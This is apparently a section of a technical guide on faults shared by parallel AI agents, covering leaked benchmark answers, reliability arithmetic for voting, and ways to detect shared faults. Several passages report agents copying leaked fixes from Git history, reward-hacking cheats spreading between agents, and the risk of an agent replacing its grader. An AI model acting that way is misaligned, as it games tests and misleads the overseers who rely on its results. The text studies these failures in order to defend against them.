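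| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% |

The agents had noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Letting agents give no answer helped a lot on average, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count worked for every model and did not reduce accuracy on tasks without faults. On three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, it cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

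For parallel agents, withholding has the further advantage of turning a silent fault into a loud one that the operator will notice.

### An answer that no agent wrote

A harness can also hide a fault that would otherwise be obvious. Wang, Wen and colleagues found this while studying Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which one agent coordinates four others, produced 58 of the runs, and teams assembled by a program produced the other 126.

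In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the coordinating agent crashed because the model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classifies as harmful, rejected a request from the agent. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text scan found no such crash in the other 126 runs.

People had already labelled each failed run with the agent responsible. For the 25 runs with an invented answer, they blamed the coordinating agent four times and another agent, usually the web browsing agent, 21 times. A developer who relied on those labels might have spent weeks improving the browsing agent. The collection contains only failures, so the scan does not show how often the filter stops runs in general. It also doesn't show whether these runs would otherwise have succeeded.

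In a parallel system, a made-up answer like this could count as a vote. The harness should instead record that the attempt ended without an answer, along with the error that stopped it.

### Failed calls that are not the tool's fault

A high rate of failed tool calls does not prove that the tools are broken. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, classified 78,295 tool calls by six small open-weight models on GAIA. In total 70.8% failed, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

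| Model | Calls that failed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% |

Most failed calls by the three weakest models never reached a tool, because the requests were malformed or the harness could not read them. These models also made far more calls than the others, which pushed up the total. The stronger models' failures were mainly calls that ran but returned an error or nothing useful, for example because of a poor search query. All six models are much weaker than current leading ones, so the 70.8% is poor evidence about a modern system.

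Checking only failed calls also misses the calls that an agent should have made but didn't. In a sample of errors by small models, *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found that about 68% were omitted calls and 32% were malformed ones. An omitted call produces no tool error, so an operator has to look for it in the agent's log.

Sometimes the model and the harness are a bad match. In Kraishan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness never ran. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models edit code best with a particular patch format, while Grok had trouble with files that showed line numbers. To find the cause, the operator can send a correct request by hand through the same parser and service. If it works, the problem is probably in the model's requests, not the tool. If it fails, every agent that uses that route may be affected, whatever its model.

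### Environments that every run shares

Parallel agents usually start from copies of one environment, so a mistake in its setup affects all of them. The mistake can make agents look better or worse than they are.

A flaw in a shared environment can raise scores, as in SWE-bench Pro. Each container is supposed to hold only the code from before the developers' fix, but the public containers also held the project's later Git history, a record of changes to the code, so an agent could look up the fix and copy it. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an audit by the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each done this in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, while most other models ignored the history. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the leak raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9 percentage points.

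A leak can also distort comparisons, because some models use it more than others. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents after finding that models had copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The leak probably explains only part of that change, since the replacement benchmark has different tasks and SWE-bench Pro had many faulty tests.

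Fixing a leak in some projects can leave it open in others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that its setup program had removed the later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After this history was removed from all 300 tasks in a multilingual benchmark, none of the eight models retested scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

A company could make the same mistake by testing agents on its own past bugs and leaving the fixes where the agents can find them. The agents would do well in the test but worse on new bugs, which have no fix to copy yet. Copying would also let agents solve tasks they would otherwise fail together, which would hide joint failures and make a beta factor estimated from the test unreliable.

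Faults in the grading environment can have an even larger effect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audited a benchmark whose grading program altered the state it was grading and did not restore it. This raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Correcting the fault lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed the order of the top agents.

Other faults lower scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Some defects were in the instructions or tests, and others arose because outside software had changed since the benchmark's release. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents.

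Limits on time and memory also affect results. Gupta and colleagues found that removing them raised scores on Terminal-Bench by roughly 5–10%. Terminal-Bench's developers later ran each task with plenty of time, memory and processing power to find limits that would not affect the results. Version 4.0, which uses those limits, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. If five agents time out on the same task, the operator should try a larger limit before concluding that the task is too hard.

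### When agents share services and files

Some shared resources change while the agents work. If five agents each send 30 requests a minute to a service that allows 100, some requests will fail even though each agent alone would be within the limit. Zhao and colleagues had rate-limit failures when their agents repeatedly sent identical requests for company filings, and fixed this by caching the results locally. But a cache gives every agent the same copy, so one bad entry can mislead them all.

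One agent can also break a service for the others. In the tests described in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), a model's erratic actions sometimes triggered a bug that crashed the server running the agents' tools. All the parallel runs on that server failed, and the researchers lost tens of hours repeating them. They decided to give each parallel run its own server in the next version.

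Problems with shared files are harder to notice. If two agents open the same settings file, and each changes a different line and saves the whole file, the second save erases the first agent's change, and neither agent sees an error. The agents may also have incompatible goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, so at most one could fully succeed. The copies didn't initially know about each other.

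### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see one another's work may copy bad methods as well as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench and included one faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task. In the team experiments, it could also open a record of its teammates' submissions, each usually labeled accepted or rejected.

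Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. When they saw only honest work, 4% cheated. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheats only partly protected later agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

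This spread is contagion, because one agent's output makes another more likely to fail. A common cause affects each agent directly, even if the agents never see one another's work. Vaid's experiment with networks of 256 agents shows the difference most clearly. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap may be because cheating was easier on some problems, but Vaid still found a large effect in smaller experiments that changed only the record.

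The same experiments also contained common causes. The faulty test affected every agent, and so did a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In the first round, before agents had anything to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When the sentence was removed, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

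The two problems need different fixes. Keeping the agents from seeing one another's work stops the copying but leaves the faulty test and the sentence in place. Correcting the test removes the reason to cheat on that task. A beta factor measured on isolated agents would also be too low for agents that share a record, so it would underestimate their joint failures.

Warnings work best before the system has accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

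### Calls with known answers

The simplest check on a tool is to send it requests whose answers the operator already knows. Each condition in the request should affect the answer. For example, if a test database contains only French customers, a query for French customers will return the right count even if the tool ignores the country. Easterbrook and Payne describe MCP Interviewer, a free program that can write and run test calls for every tool on an MCP server.

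Some checks work even when the operator doesn't know the correct answer. One is to change a filter's value and see whether the result changes. In the study by Dip and colleagues, this caught 26 of 28 misnamed filters that the services had ignored. They also checked that the number of French customers who cancelled plus the number of other customers who cancelled equalled the total number who cancelled. If 120 of 1,000 cancellations were French, the two counts should be 120 and 880. A service that ignores the country returns 1,000 for both groups, so the sum is 2,000 and the check fails.

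The extra queries matter more than another model's judgement. When a language model checked the counts without these queries and the harness blocked those the model rated unreliable, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the model also had the query results, 6.1% were wrong.

Consistency checks cannot catch every fault. Last month's database would pass the test on French customers because its counts would still add up. The operator can find stale data by adding a test record and seeing whether the count rises. Checks also leave some tasks unanswered. When a quarter of tasks had faults, the system that withheld counts that failed the check answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without that system, about 25% of answers were wrong. For faults that cleared after one or two calls, repeating each call worked better.

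### A second implementation

Another check is to compute the same result another way, for example by downloading the customer records and counting them with a separate program. If the results differ, at least one method is wrong, though the difference doesn't show which. Agreement is useful only if the methods do not share the faulty part, such as an outdated database.

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that recalculates totals from the rows an agent retrieved and checks other figures against the tool results. It also uses a stronger model to guide the agent after an error. Together these measures raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Recalculating would not have caught the $32,000 revenue figure, because that was the correct total for the rows the tool returned. To catch it, the monitor would also have needed the table's row count.

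### A reference run in each fresh environment

Before agents start work, the operator can run a known good solution in the environment they will use, with the same account, network rules and limits on time and memory. If the solution fails, the setup or the tests need repair. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks the official solutions failed the benchmarks' own tests, usually because the environment had changed since release.

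The reference run should use a fixed script instead of an agent, because agents vary too much between runs. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same agent without an injected fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The operator should also grade the result twice without changing anything in between. A different second score would show that the grading program alters what it grades.

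An environment can contain leaked answers even if the reference run succeeds, so the operator can search the container for the known solution, including the Git history and any mounted folders. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a repair in which the agent receives a new repository with a single starting version and the container blocks access to GitHub. The original history returns only when the tests run. The researchers warn that this repair may not block every route to the solution.

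### Pinned versions and separate workspaces

Pinning means fixing the exact version of each program and input so that the environment cannot change unnoticed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) records the versions of the harness, tools and task inputs as hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents. If results change, comparing the hashes shows whether any of these parts changed too. Pinning also preserves existing faults, and an operator usually cannot pin an outside service. Operators therefore need to repeat calls with known answers even when every local version is the same.

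Each agent should also have its own workspace, created new for each attempt, so that agents cannot overwrite each other's files. The grader needs a separate container too. *Harbor Adapters* warns that an agent sharing a container with the grader can replace the grader's software so that every solution passes. A reference run usually won't reveal this weakness, because it typically bypasses the part the agent can alter. Separate containers created from the same image still share any faults in that image.

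The operator needs to distinguish infrastructure failures from agent failures. The software that runs *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries an attempt only when the infrastructure caused the failure. Retrying poor solutions as well would give the agent several chances and raise its score. The benchmark reports results with and without these retries.

Discarded attempts can reveal a shared fault. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a later version of the Terminal-Bench audit, excluded infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of the original attempts, from its analysis of agents' mistakes. Excluding them makes sense when comparing agents, but an operator who wants a reliable system should keep the records. If several attempts stopped at the same time with the same error, they probably had the same cause.

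## Giving parallel agents different inputs

Checking a shared input catches some faults, but any that the checks miss still reach every agent. Input diversification gives the agents different sources, tools, tests or environments, so that a missed fault affects fewer of them. It helps only if the alternatives do not contain the same fault, and it can make results worse if they are much less reliable than the input they replace.

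### What to vary

| What differs between agents | Faults that no longer reach them all | Faults that still can |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence root | A wrong or stale record in one source | A mistake that the sources copied from an unrecorded common origin |
| Search service | Missing pages or bad ranking in one index | An error in the page itself |
| Search queries | One poor wording that misses the right page | A stale or incomplete index |
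| Tool implementation | A dropped filter or a parsing bug | Wrong data in the database that the tools read |
| Environment image | An old program or a missing package | An outdated repository snapshot copied into every image |
| Tests | A requirement that one test writer overlooked | A requirement missing from the task description |

In the vote on deleting a function, three of the five agents relied on a usage monitor that had lost contact with the billing servers. If one of the three had read the billing servers' request log instead, the monitor's false count would have reached only two agents, too few to approve the deletion. The log has to come straight from the servers, because a dashboard that displays the monitor's count would look like another source but repeat the same false count.

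Two versions of an input are not enough to protect a majority vote among an odd number of agents, because one version always goes to a majority, and a fault in that version can decide the vote. Three versions are enough for a vote of any size if the operator divides the agents evenly between them. In a simulation by He and Yu, three reviewers who all relied on a faulty source approved an unsafe action in 99.6% of trials, and they still approved it in 86.7% when the fault reached only two of them. An operator who has only two versions can require both to lead to the same answer before acting, but this blocks some good actions.

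### N-version programming

Software engineers have long tried to make systems more reliable by building in diversity. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions on each input and uses the output that most of them give. Airbus used two versions of a program in the flap controls of the A310.

The case for voting among separately written programs rested on the assumption that they fail independently. If they did, the vote would make up for fairly unreliable programs. Someone suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

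*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each program, because a single set would have filtered the same faults from every program. They then ran every program on a million more tests.

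Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. That is about ten times as many shared failures as would be expected from the programs' individual failure rates if failures were independent.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results at the program's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped make less ambiguous. Drawing students from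 two universities did not help, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both.

The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. They had originally concluded only that the method may still improve reliability, but perhaps by less than the independence calculation predicts.

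### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs could fail together even if their authors had nothing to do with one another. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programs come from randomly chosen programmers, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

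P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the product of their individual failure probabilities. The actual probability is higher unless every input is equally hard. Suppose each input in one half of the set causes 40% of programs to fail, and each input in the other half causes 60% to fail. A randomly chosen program then fails on 50% of inputs on average, but two randomly chosen programs both fail on 26%, rather than the 25% that independence would give.

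The difference is larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard, as in real software. In one of the paper's examples, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail over 100,000 times less often than one program. Because difficulty varies, the vote fails only about 100 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs instead of five.

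Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong, as it did with the wrong document in the earlier example. This is why, in another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the overall failure rate fell as versions were added, up to seven, and then rose.

### Varying the data instead of the program

In this model, every version receives the same input. Ammann and Knight proposed the reverse, which they called data diversity, in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). They ran one program on several inputs that meant the same thing. Faulty programs often fail only in small regions of the input space, so a slightly different input may avoid the failure.

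They described two arrangements, the retry block and the N-copy system. A retry block runs the program and tests the result. If the result is unacceptable, it alters the input and runs the program again. An N-copy system runs several copies of the program at once, each on its own version of the input, and takes a vote on the outputs.

Ammann and Knight tested the retry block on seven known faults in the missile programs. Radar is imprecise, so they moved each radar point a short distance in a random direction. With moves of 0.1, on coordinates that ran from −40 to 40, and up to three retries, four of the faults stopped causing failures. Failures from two others fell by 93% and 97%, and failures from the last fell by only 25%. Moves of 0.001 still eliminated failures from the first four faults but reduced failures from the other three by only 1% to 20%. In calculating these results, they assumed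 that the test of each result was always right, which is far from true of the test suites discussed earlier.

An operator can apply the same idea to agents by wording each one's query differently, changing the order of the documents, or having one agent request a total while another requests the parts and adds them up. This helps against faults that depend on the form of the request, such as a service ignoring a filter. It doesn't help when the data is wrong, because five differently worded queries to a stale index can all return the same outdated page.

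### Repeating the experiment with language models

Coding agents make N-version programming much cheaper because a new version no longer needs a new team. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had 23 models in five agent systems each implement the missile specification in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

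Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same tests. The main cause of these matching failures was a geometry mistake that appeared in all three languages and several agent systems. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Angle calculations again caused failures. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured some angles the other way round, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's precision.

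Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average program would have failed about 173 times. The groups that failed at all failed on about 416 tests on average and never on more than 419. Most of them probably contained two programs with the same circle mistake, so the third was outvoted.

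Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which kinds of variety help most. They had 12 models solve 224 competition problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared the actual gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. The table shows the share of the expected gain that votes of three achieved:

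| What varied | Same for all three programs | Different for at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

Overall, a single program was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. The calculation of the expected gain assumes that all of a problem's tests, ordinary and edge-case, are equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from hard tests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. The best pairing of models reached 97%, but the stronger of the two reached 98% alone.

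Programs that fail on different tests may still share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined one problem on which 34 partly correct programs had failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the programs made the same underlying error: they relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged. Counting failure patterns would therefore have greatly overstated the programs' diversity.

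Both studies gave every model the same specification, so they show how much varying the models can achieve when the input stays the same. Prompt style had only a small effect, which suggests that telling agents to think differently is a weak substitute for giving them different information. Ron and colleagues note that their experiment did not cover failures outside the code, such as a crashed tool or a network outage.

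### Three models or three sources

A simulation by He and Yu compares using different models with using different sources. Under a two-of-three vote, three different models that relied on one faulty source approved an unsafe action in 96.8% of trials. Three copies of one model, each with a separate source, approved it in 6.7% of trials when one source was faulty. The misled copy could not approve the action alone, so another copy had to make a mistake of its own.

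These reviewers were simulated, each with a programmed probability of accepting a false reading, and were not language models. The results closely match the formula for a vote, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic of shared faults. It cannot show how often real models would accept the reading or notice a problem with it.

To test real models, He and Yu specified a benchmark of 120 decisions, 80 of them unsafe, about actions such as deleting servers and granting access. Each decision comes with three sets of evidence, and in the unsafe cases one set contains a fault. Like the simulation, the protocol compares the four combinations of shared or separate evidence and one or several models. They published the tasks and protocol but no results.

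The benchmark will probably favour separate sources more than ordinary work does, because each set of evidence contains everything needed for the decision, and the other two are correct whenever one is faulty. In ordinary work, alternative sources are often incomplete, out of date or contain errors of their own.

### One document for each agent

Some systems create separate inputs by dividing up the results of one search. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced an early example, RobustRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using documents retrieved by a search. The model usually reads them all at once, so one bad passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG instead gets an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

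RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly on the RealtimeQA question set when nobody had tampered with the passages, compared with 69% for the usual method. For 38% of the questions, it could guarantee a correct answer if tampering stayed within a defined limit. In tests with planted text, it cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

An answer that depends on two passages is hard to find this way, because no single call includes both. *PRA-RAG* (2026) uses larger pieces, which keep more context together but also spread each bad text more widely. By default it retrieves eight texts, draws several samples of three, and combines the results. If one of the eight texts is bad, it will be in 37.5% of such samples, and if two are bad, 64% of the samples will contain at least one of them.

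Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, let the agents respond to one another. In their system, MADAM-RAG, each agent answers from one document, and another model call summarises the answers. The agents then see the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The table compares this with giving one model all the documents at once:

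| Model | Planted errors: all together | Planted errors: one per agent | Mixed conflicts: all together | Mixed conflicts: one per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The questions with planted errors come from the FaithEval benchmark and have one right answer. The mixed set, RAMDocs, adds irrelevant documents and ambiguous names. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born and the documents cover two people with that name, the system has to give both birth years and leave out a false one. Dividing the documents helped much less on RAMDocs than on FaithEval.

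Most of the improvement on planted errors came before the agents saw one another's answers. Llama scored 37.8% after one round and 43.1% after up to three. Further rounds also let one agent's error influence the others, and they require more model calls. A typical RAMDocs question has five or six documents, so three rounds take about 20 model calls instead of one.

MADAM-RAG gives each agent a different document, but several documents can draw on the same source. If three documents copied the same mistake, three agents will argue for it. The researchers tested something similar by adding up to three documents that supported the same false answer. MADAM-RAG's score fell as they added more of these documents, although it stayed above the other methods' scores. Grouping copies before assigning documents to agents would address this, to the extent that the operator can identify the copies.

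Dividing the documents also makes the result depend on how well each agent reads its share. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tested a related method on conflicting Chinese and English documents. The method did better than a single model call when the documents followed fixed templates, but worse when researchers rewrote them in more natural language. It still scored perfectly when given the correct facts from each document, so the errors came from extracting the facts rather than combining them.

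The combining step may work better if it uses information about why the answers differ. For example, if agents disagree because the question is ambiguous, choosing the majority answer would discard a correct one. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a finding that telling a model what kind of conflict its documents contained improved accuracy by about 24 percentage points.

None of these methods can recover a page that the search failed to find. To get such a page, some agents need another search service or a source outside the collection.

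### Tests that different agents write separately

If an operator checks every attempt against one test suite, a gap in that suite can let through a wrong patch from any agent. The operator can instead have three agents each write a suite from the task description, without seeing one another's tests or any patches, and then run every patch against all three suites. Running each patch only against its author's tests would be a much weaker check, because an agent that misunderstands the task may write tests that fit its misunderstanding.

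In the earlier example, 30% of patches were correct, and a suite accepted 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what three such suites would achieve if their errors were independent, and if half of the wrong patches that each suite accepts get past all three:

| Rule | Correct patches accepted | Passing patches that are correct, independent errors | Passing patches that are correct, half of false passes shared |
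|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one suite | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Pass two of three | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| Pass all three | 86% | 99.7% | 88% |

Requiring a patch to pass two of three test suites is clearly better than relying on one suite, even when the suites share many gaps. Requiring it to pass all three helps a lot if the suites' errors are independent. If half of the false passes are shared, requiring all three rejects many more correct patches with no benefit. The description is a likely source of shared gaps, so someone should still compare it with what users need.

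Comparing the programs' outputs, as suggested earlier for auditing a suite, misses a fault if all the versions give the same wrong output. In another appendix to the NASA report, Brilliant and Knight note that faults with identical effects were very rare in the programs from the 1986 experiment. More often, two faults caused failures together on some inputs but separately on others, where a comparison would reveal them. Comparison seems less promising for the programs by coding agents, since over half of the pairs with failures failed on exactly the same tests.

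### When a weaker source is worth adding

Suppose three agents share a source that is wrong on 2% of tasks, and always repeat what it says. Their vote then also fails on 2%. The operator could leave one agent on this source and give the other two separate sources, but the new sources are less reliable. Let p be the error rate of the main source and q the error rate of each added one. The vote fails if both added sources are wrong, or if the main source and exactly one added source are wrong:

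q² + 2pq(1 − q)

With p at 2%, this gives:

| Each added source is wrong | Majority fails |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 0.9% |
| 12.5% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |

Adding two sources that are each four times as likely to be wrong as the main one still cuts the failure rate by more than half. If each is wrong more than 12.5% of the time, adding them raises the failure rate, because they too often outvote the main source when it is right.

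The break-even point has a simple form when written as odds:

q / (1 − q) = √(p / (1 − p))

A source that is wrong 2% of the time has odds of 1 to 49 of being wrong. The square root of those odds is 1 to 7, so added sources can be wrong up to 12.5% of the time and still improve the vote. This limit would be 25% if the main source were wrong 10% of the time, and about 3% if it were wrong once in 1,000 tasks. Sources that improve the vote are therefore harder to find when the existing source is more accurate.

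The calculation assumes the sources' errors are independent. If the two added sources are each wrong on 8% of tasks, they would both be wrong on 0.64% by chance. If they were both wrong on more than 1.75%, the vote would do worse than the main source alone. This could easily happen if they sometimes copied each other. If one always copied the other, the vote would fail on 8% of tasks.

It also assumes that the agents make no mistakes of their own. Suppose each one misreads a correct source 5% of the time. With the shared source, voting corrects most of the misreadings, and the vote fails on 2.7% of tasks. With the two 8% sources added, it fails on 3.1%, because an agent with a wrong source and an agent that misreads a correct one can together outvote the third. The two setups fail equally often when the misreading rate is about 3.5%.

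With more agents, the operator can solve this problem by putting three agents on each source and taking a vote within each group, then among the three groups. With the same 5% misreading rate, nine agents arranged this way fail on 1.2% of tasks, compared with 2.0% for nine agents on the main source.

As in the earlier calculations, counting any two errors as a failure is cautious, because if two wrong sources give different answers, the operator has an unresolved task instead of a wrong result.

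Improving the main source may be better than adding others. Halving its error rate to 1% would achieve almost as much as adding the two 8% sources, without the work of maintaining them. Separate sources are more useful when the operator cannot inspect or correct the main one, as with a commercial search service.

### More disagreement and more upkeep

Separate sources make agents disagree more often. In He and Yu's simulation, reviewers disagreed in 26% of trials when they shared a faulty source and in 91% when they used separate sources. Every one of those trials contained a fault, so the disagreement was useful. In ordinary work, much of the disagreement comes from errors in the weaker sources. If the main source is wrong on 2% of tasks and two weaker sources are each wrong on 8%, at least one source is wrong on 17% of tasks, and in most of those cases the main source is right.

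The effect of disagreement depends on how the system responds to it. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two versions of its control program and turned the signals red if the results differed. Stopping trains is safe, but disruptive if it happens often. If all three agents had to approve an action, and each source's errors were as likely to favour approval as refusal, a wrong approval would require all three sources to fail, which happens on about one task in 8,000. But errors in the sources would also block 17% of good actions.

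Each alternative needs its own upkeep, including test queries with known answers and checks for stale data. An environment image with different package versions can protect against a bad package, but an agent may then solve the task for a setup that the company doesn't use. Alternatives can also lose their independence without any change by the operator, for example if two search companies begin buying results from the same index, so the operator has to trace the sources again from time to time.

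## Detecting a shared fault during a run and recovering from it

Some shared faults get past the checks before a run, and others appear after the agents have started, for example when a search index stops updating. The operator then has to notice the fault without knowing the right answers, and hold back any irreversible action.

### Why agreement is a poor alarm

Disagreement between agents can be a poor alarm for a shared fault. In an earlier example, three agents shared a document that was wrong in 5% of tasks. Each agent failed 90% of the time when the document was wrong and 5% of the time when it was right. Suppose that agents misled by the document all repeat its error, while agents that fail for their own reasons give different answers. All three then agree on 86% of tasks with a right document and on 73% of tasks with a wrong one. An alarm that sounded at every disagreement would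 miss nearly three-quarters of the wrong documents, and about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

The problem gets worse if the document is more persuasive. If the agents followed a wrong document 99% of the time, they would agree on 97% of the tasks where it was wrong, which is more often than they would agree when it was right.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that adding agents does not solve the problem when they learn about the truth only through something they share, such as one stored page. The agents respond to the page in the same way whether it is right or wrong, so no statistic based on their answers can separate a right consensus from a wrong one. The paper's model also sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the pages that list no hazard are out of date, and the agents have no other evidence, any rule for combining their answers will be wrong on at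 least 20% of those pages. The proof does not apply if an agent has evidence from elsewhere.

Shared evidence can increase agreement on both right and wrong answers. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, asked 34 models 169 radiology questions, with and without a report compiled from a curated collection. For each question, every model received the same report. The reports raised the median share of models that chose the most popular answer from 85% to 97%. Agreement grew around a correct answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11. The reports helped overall, raising the average share of models that answered correctly from 74% to 81%. A less carefully checked collection could easily produce more agreement on wrong answers.

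Discussion among the agents does not protect against shared faults either. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of agents the answers that people had chosen before discussing a logic puzzle. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not use a memorised solution, groups of agents in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read one shared feed, and the system accepted rumours more than half the time after a majority vote, even when a judging model with access to the original material reviewed the answers.

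### Signals that do help

More useful signals come from details of the errors, from other tasks, or from evidence the agents did not share:

| Signal | Why it suggests a shared fault | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents make the same unusual error | They are unlikely to have invented it separately | The models learned the error in training |
| Many unrelated tasks fail at once | Something they have in common may have changed | A batch of harder tasks |
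| A check with a known answer fails | The tool or index is wrong on a case the operator understands | The expected answer is out of date |
| A source that no agent used contradicts them | Their own sources may contain the same error | The new source is wrong |

A shared error is good evidence of a shared fault only if it is unusual, because models often make the same ordinary mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of over 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The same wrong multiple-choice answer from three agents is therefore weak evidence of a bad document, much weaker than three agents reporting the same obsolete price to the cent.

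To detect a shared fault from failures across many tasks, the operator needs to know the normal failure rate. Suppose two tasks an hour usually end without an answer. If tasks fail independently, eight or more will fail in the same hour only about once every 900 hours. A silent fault will not raise this count, because the agents still answer, but it may change the answers measurably. For example, the share of searches that return zero results might suddenly double.

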